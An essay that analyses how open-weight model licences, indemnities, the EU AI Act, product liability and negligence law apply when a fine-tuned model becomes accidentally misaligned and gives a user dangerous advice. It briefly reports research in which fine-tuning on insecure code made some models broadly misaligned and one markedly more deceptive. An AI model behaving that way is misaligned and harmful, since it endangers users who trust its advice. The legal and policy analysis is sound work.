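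Removal prevents new downloads, but the deployer's private copy would keep working, and anyone who had saved the weights could upload them elsewhere. For a model that is dangerous by accident, the site could do better by leaving the page up with a prominent warning, which people who had already downloaded the weights might see when they returned.

### Who pays for the harm

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. The Llama 3.2 licence requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to the licensee's use or distribution of the Llama Materials. NVIDIA's clause also explicitly covers derivatives and outputs. Neither company has to show that the licensee acted intentionally or carelessly, or even breached the licence.

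This makes the indemnity one of the few terms that clearly cover unintended misalignment. Suppose the user follows the chatbot's advice, is injured and sues Meta. Meta's disclaimers might not defeat the claim, since the user never agreed to them. Meta could then demand that the tuner pay, because the claim arose from a model the tuner distributed. It could also demand payment from the second person and the deployer if they had accepted the terms. It would presumably pursue whoever had the most money.

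This is hard on hobbyists, who could owe Meta the cost of a lawsuit because of an unlucky random seed. But a hobbyist may be unable to pay, so the clause protects the licensor best when the developer is a company. Companies have lawyers who read licences, and the risk of having to pay might persuade some of them to test their models more thoroughly.

An indemnity determines only who bears the loss. It pays the user nothing directly and leaves the misaligned model in circulation. It also takes effect only if someone makes a claim against the licensor, and an injured user would probably sue the deployer first.

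The indemnity clause may even discourage Meta from terminating a licence. The Llama 3.2 licence lists the clauses that continue after termination, and the indemnity is not among them, so a tuner could argue that it does not cover claims that arise later. Meta would reply that the indemnity covers everything the tuner distributed before termination, but it could avoid the argument by leaving the licence in force.

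Google's Gemma terms contain no indemnity. BigCode's terms require a licensee to indemnify the contributors only against claims that arise because the licensee offered its own customers a warranty, support or some other commitment.

### The enforcement record

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, although they thought there had been good opportunities. People had modified open image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences effectively prohibit. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used such models, but the models' developers did not sue.

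The best-known test of Meta's policy came a few months later. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military research institute, had used a Llama model for military purposes (carried by Daily Maverick, 2024). Meta's policy expressly bans military use. Molly Montgomery, a public policy director at Meta, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that the alleged role of one outdated model was "irrelevant" given how much China was already investing in AI.

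Reuters noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms because its models are public. Gizmodo concluded that Meta had no recourse, and RSIS (2025), a think tank in Singapore, called enforcement of the ban "a challenge". Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* said the policy had "no teeth". It also pointed out that Meta announced a few days later that the US military could use its models.

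This should have been an easy case for a licensor because the policy named the forbidden use, the researchers acted deliberately, and journalists identified both the researchers and the model. Yet Meta reportedly responded only by saying that it had not authorised the use. In the worked case, the breach would be less obvious, and the licensor would first have to discover the problem itself.

Some of these companies are among the largest in the world and can afford to sue, but Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI developers have strategic reasons not to. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own standard terms strictly would strengthen the websites' case against it. If it lost, the judgment could weaken everyone's licences. A developer seems particularly unlikely to take these risks over a well-meaning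 tuner's accident.

### Critics and defenders

In her July 2023 blog post *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible*, Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open-source licensing, questioned whether the use restrictions in the RAIL licences were enforceable. She also sketched two structures that would close gaps in enforcement.

Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, praised her proposals and agreed about the enforcement gaps, but asked what legal rule would deprive vague restrictions of effect, as she had suggested. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.) He has a point, because courts routinely interpret unclear contracts. But Henderson and Lemley expect vague restrictions to meet more resistance than specific ones, and a licensor could not be sure that a word such as "harm" covers an accidental defect. The enforcement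 gaps matter more here, because they would remain even if every restriction were clear.

The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, says that use restrictions let a licensor act if it identifies a misuse, but acknowledges that enforcement mechanisms are still under development. Defenders of these licences do not rely only on lawsuits, since they also expect large companies to comply to avoid litigation and bad publicity, and hope that the licences will establish shared norms.

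The critics themselves offer some support for this. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can serve as a signal and that corporate users may obey them to avoid an expensive dispute. They cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it. Machine-learning researchers take licence terms seriously too. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google over its alleged use of ChatGPT's output to train a model, which Google denied.

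Private terms can also prohibit conduct that a US government could not ban. For example, a company may forbid its licensees to produce hateful or false speech, much of which the First Amendment protects from legislation.

Henderson and Lemley nevertheless warn against relying on this signal. Responsible people may obey terms that bad actors ignore, and policymakers may believe that a problem is under control when it isn't. They cite Llama 3.2's ban on circumventing safety measures, which has no exception for good-faith safety research. A licensor cannot test every derivative itself, so it depends partly on outside researchers to find those that are accidentally misaligned. A licence that makes these researchers nervous could leave more misaligned derivatives undiscovered.

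The argument from norms is stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Someone who trains a model to help with fraud will ignore a norm against fraud, but the tuner in the worked case wanted a good programming assistant and would probably be dismayed to learn what the model tells people. A polite message with a few sample answers might persuade the tuner to withdraw the model quickly, without anyone having to prove a breach of the licence or a copyright in the model. The tuner could then tell the second person, who could tell the deployer, if each knew who had taken the model next.

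## When the base model carries no use restrictions

If the tuner in the worked case had started from Google's Gemma 4, the tuned model could have given the same dangerous advice. No acceptable use policy or safeguard clause would have applied to it, because Google released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A growing number of important open-weight models have similarly permissive licences, and nearly all the rules about how their derivatives behave come from public law.

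### The licence changes of 2026

On 2 April, Google announced Gemma 4 as the first models in the Gemma family under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the same licence on 10 August, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A day later, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together.

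Meta treated its larger model differently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that in August Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights on 15 October under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business whose group earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement before it offers the model through an online interface. That condition is a limit on who may sell access rather than a use restriction. Meta's announcement lists no forbidden uses, but its Llama licences since 2023 have all included an acceptable use policy, so a tuner should read the new licence before assuming it has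 none.

Many Chinese and European developers already used permissive licences. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to some early models but now uses the MIT licence. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and the French company Mistral did the same with its Mistral 3 family in December 2025.

| Models | Licence | Use restrictions in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Mistral 3, many Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | None |
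| Recent DeepSeek models | MIT | None |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | OpenMDW 1.1 | None |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Commercial limits; Meta's announcement mentions no forbidden uses |
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Meta's community licences | Yes |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Gemma terms | Yes |
| BLOOM, StarCoder, early Stable Diffusion | OpenRAIL licences | Yes |

Some of the models most relevant to unintended misalignment have permissive licences. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained open models on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned on both seeds. Neither model's licence restricts how it can be used. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 resisted most kinds of misbehaviour in the EMERGE benchmark but became much more deceptive.

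### Old terms on old models

A permissive licence for a new model does not change the terms of earlier ones. On the day Gemma 4 was released, Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. Nearly all of them must be based on earlier versions, so Google's use restrictions still apply to them, whatever licence label their makers chose.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires notices and compliance with Meta's acceptable use policy. Someone who receives Llama inside a finished product is exempt from section 2, which contains extra commercial terms for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The exemption does not cover the acceptable use policy.

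An older model's terms can also apply to a new model through its training data. Suppose a tuner asks Gemma 3 for thousands of answers and trains Gemma 4 to imitate them. The result would probably count as a derivative under the older Gemma terms and carry Google's old restrictions, even though Gemma 4's weights came with an Apache licence. If the answers came from Llama 3.2, Meta's naming rule would apply instead. Someone who checked only the base model's licence would miss either obligation.

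### Why developers dropped the restrictions

Google's stated reasons are autonomy, control and clarity. Clarity here means that developers can build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". This complaint about custom licences is reasonable, given how many developers ask what they allow. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the change for the same reason. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called its licence "clean" and a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

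According to Nolan, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay published with Muse Glimmer that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He presented Chinese developers as the main competition. A restrictive licence is a disadvantage against a rival that offers its models under the MIT licence, so competition probably explains part of Meta's decision to remove its acceptable use policy. This is an inference, since Zuckerberg was defending open models in general.

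Neither company claims that use restrictions failed to prevent harm. Meta still has safety concerns about openness. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and it keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. The extra training is less dependable in derivatives than in the original model.

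The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit organisation that maintains the Open Source Definition, has long opposed use restrictions and has repeatedly said that Meta's Llama licences are not open source. Its separate definition of open-source AI, from October 2024, requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires the code and detailed information about the training data, so the OSI-approved Apache licence on Gemma 4's weights does not by itself make the model open-source AI by OSI's standard.

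Supporters of RAIL licences accept that these licences do not meet the Open Source Definition. They argue that a model's capacity for harm justifies departing from it, and that a licence is open enough if it lets people copy and modify the model for free. Their argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, where a clear prohibition can give a licensor or hosting site grounds to act.

Switching to Apache 2.0 removes less protection against accidental misalignment than it seems to, because most of the old prohibitions would not have covered the developer who fine-tuned the model. The larger loss is a contract in which the licensor could have required testing. Such a requirement might conflict less with open-source principles than a list of prohibited uses does, because it would not single out any field of use. But it would still burden everyone who shares a modified model, and the widely used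 open-source licences have no similar requirement.

### What Apache 2.0 requires

Apache 2.0 lets the tuner modify the model and publish the result, provided that the tuner supplies a copy of the licence, keeps the existing copyright and attribution notices, and includes the text of any "NOTICE" file that came with the model. Modified files must carry prominent notices that the tuner changed them.

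The notices need not describe how the model's behaviour has changed. The duty to give notice may not apply if the tuner publishes a LoRA adapter, because the adapter is a new file and the original weights are unchanged. A deployer that runs the chatbot on its own server and distributes no files does not have to give notice.

Apache also lets the tuner license the modifications under different terms. A cautious tuner could attach use restrictions or require the second person to publish safety tests. The tuner does not have to do this, and the original Gemma 4 would remain available without those terms.

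The rest of the licence mostly protects the licensor. It provides the model "as is", without any warranty, and makes the recipient responsible for deciding whether using or redistributing it is appropriate. The recipient cannot claim damages from the licensor, except in a few cases such as grossly negligent acts. These terms do not require the tuner to make the derivative safe, and they do not stop a claim by the injured user, who received no licence from the licensor or the tuner.

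A licence that doesn't restrict use can still determine who pays for an accident. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement of April 2026 has no use restrictions, and licensees may redistribute a derivative under conditions much like Apache's. But the agreement keeps the broad indemnity from NVIDIA's October 2025 licence, whereas Apache 2.0 requires an indemnity only from redistributors who choose to offer a warranty or take on other liability. A tuner comparing two "open" licences could easily miss this difference.

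Advice in a model card does not replace the missing use restrictions. NVIDIA intends the full-precision version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning mainly as a starting point for customisation. NVIDIA states in the model card that putting fine-tuned models into AI systems "requires additional testing" with data from the intended use, but this statement is in a passage about software integration, not in the licence. Klyman's 2024 list of models without acceptable use policies, many of them under Apache 2.0 or MIT, includes similar advice, such as one card's warning against human-facing use "without further guardrails and user consent".

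### Usage policies beside a permissive licence

Some developers publish a usage policy separately from a permissive licence, as Alibaba does for Qwen. The hosting company Baseten describes Muse Glimmer similarly, stating in *Meta AI* that Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, modification and redistribution "subject to its terms and usage policy". The Apache licence does not mention a usage policy, and a vendor's summary cannot add one to it.

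Such a policy binds the tuner only if the tuner agreed to it. Publishing it on a website is not enough, but a click-through page before the download could make it a separate agreement. Even then, a breach would probably not end the Apache licence, which grants copyright permission irrevocably, subject only to its own terms. The developer could sue for breach of the separate contract, but proving a loss would be difficult.

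The second person has an even better defence, because the tuner can pass on the model under Apache 2.0, which does not require passing on the policy.

A policy binds customers of a hosted service if the service's terms include it. For example, a company that offers Muse Glimmer through an online interface can forbid customers to seek medical advice from it, even though the Apache licence does not.

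### When a tuner becomes a provider under EU law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" (roughly, whoever develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market). The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must list any acceptable use policy that applies, but the Act does not require a provider to have one.

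In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. They do so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, and EU courts could interpret the AI Act differently.

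A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose the tuner trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 3 million tokens of code:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the licensor trained the original model on 10 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 6.4 × 10²³. The tuner has used roughly a millionth of the threshold. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, so the tuner would have to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens, a third of the licensor's total, to become a provider.

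A tuner who does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took can use a fixed threshold instead. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines set this at a third of 10²³ operations. That is a much lower threshold in this case, but still about 58,000 times the compute the tuner used.

The result is similar for a real model. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, and NVIDIA trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, its initial training took at least 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Someone fine-tuning the model would need about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach a third of that.

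Small fine-tunes also need little hardware or time. Hugging Face reports that one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for LoRA fine-tuning of Muse Glimmer, and eight are enough to retrain all its weights. At a plausible speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a single processor would finish the tuner's 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations in about 24 minutes. It would take about 50 years to reach the threshold of 6.4 × 10²³ operations.

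The compute test is easy to apply and spares hobbyists from paperwork meant for large developers. But it is a poor test for unintended misalignment, which very short training runs can cause. A regulator could argue that severe misalignment is itself a significant change, regardless of compute. However, the Commission chose its threshold so that people who fine-tune models could predict whether their changes would count, and it expected few modifications to cross that threshold.

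Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to a safety test either. The new provider's duties would be limited to the modification, and for a model without systemic risk, that means documenting the modification and its training data. The Act requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk.

The Act also regulates finished AI systems, so the deployer is in a different position. A company that launches a chatbot under its own name is the provider of that system and must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. If it sells the chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, it must also manage risks and test the system. A chatbot that answers everyday questions usually falls outside the high-risk category, even if some of its answers are dangerous.

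### How use restrictions affect the open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They do not have to keep the technical documentation or give the required information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

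To qualify, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, or that impose extra conditions once a user reaches a certain size. Meta's 700-million-user clause therefore counts against Llama, and the $20 million threshold probably counts against Muse Spark Open.

The guidelines leave some room for proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. A ban on building weapons could qualify. BigScience's complete ban on medical advice would be harder to defend, because it also covers correct and carefully supervised advice. A provider that wants certainty has an obvious reason to choose Apache 2.0 and drop the use restrictions.

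Muse Spark Open might also lose the exemption if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate it would pass that threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens. Meta's announcement does not give the number of training tokens.

A provider must normally give companies that build on its model information about it, including its capabilities and limitations. The exemption removes this duty for open-source providers, so the tuner in the worked case may receive less information about a model with an open licence than about one with a restrictive licence. The exemption does not directly affect the tuner, who is too small to be a provider.

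### Product liability

An injured user can sue without relying on any licence. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless or intended harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. Contract terms cannot limit this liability towards the injured person, so the disclaimers in Apache 2.0 would not protect the deployer.

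If the deployer in the worked case is a business, it is the most likely defendant, because it made the chatbot. It could also be liable for a defect in a component, such as the merged model. The tuner's position depends on whether it published the weights as part of a commercial activity, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside one. That exemption would protect a hobbyist but not a company that publishes a fine-tuned model to attract customers. Such a company could count as the manufacturer of a component, or as a manufacturer because it substantially modified the original model.

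A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the knowledge available in the world, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Researchers have published tests for emergent misalignment since 2025, so a tuner who never ran one would find the defence hard to use. This reverses the incentive in Meta's "known dangers" clause. The defence would be more plausible if the misalignment had a trigger that nobody could have found with existing methods.

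The most serious obstacle for the user is that the harm came from advice. In *Krone* (2021), a reader was injured after an Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service and not part of the printed paper. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product.

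A deployer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information of the same kind. The user could reply that the newspaper only published a columnist's mistake, whereas the software itself generated the dangerous answer. The user's argument seems stronger, since producing answers is what the product does, but the court has not yet decided this question for a chatbot.

A US court made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The judge also let a claim continue against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a model's supplier can face a claim even when another company runs the chatbot. The parties agreed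 to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on either question.

### Negligence and state law

Negligence requires carelessness but not an intention to harm. The user would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the injury. Because the deployer offers the chatbot to the public, it owes this duty more clearly than the tuner.

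A claim against the tuner would depend heavily on foreseeability. In the worked case, broad misalignment was hard to foresee, but some loss of safety was not. The user could therefore argue that a reasonable tuner would have run a basic check or warned recipients that nobody had run one. The user could cite NVIDIA's advice to test fine-tuned models as evidence of what careful developers do, although that advice is not a licence term. The warning would have taken only a sentence in the model card, so omitting it would be harder to excuse than omitting an expensive test.

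Two California statutes apply to tuners however much compute they use, and both took effect in January 2026. The training data law, AB 2013, covers anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians or substantially modifies one, whether or not they charge for it. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance. The developer must publish a summary of the training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The tuner in the worked case would have to describe the coding dataset, which might help someone trace the dangerous advice back to it. The law does not require the tuner to check the code for flaws or to test the model.

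The other statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The tuner therefore could not defeat a Californian negligence claim by blaming the model for behaviour that nobody had trained into it. But the statute leaves other defences available, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that the deployer's choices caused it.
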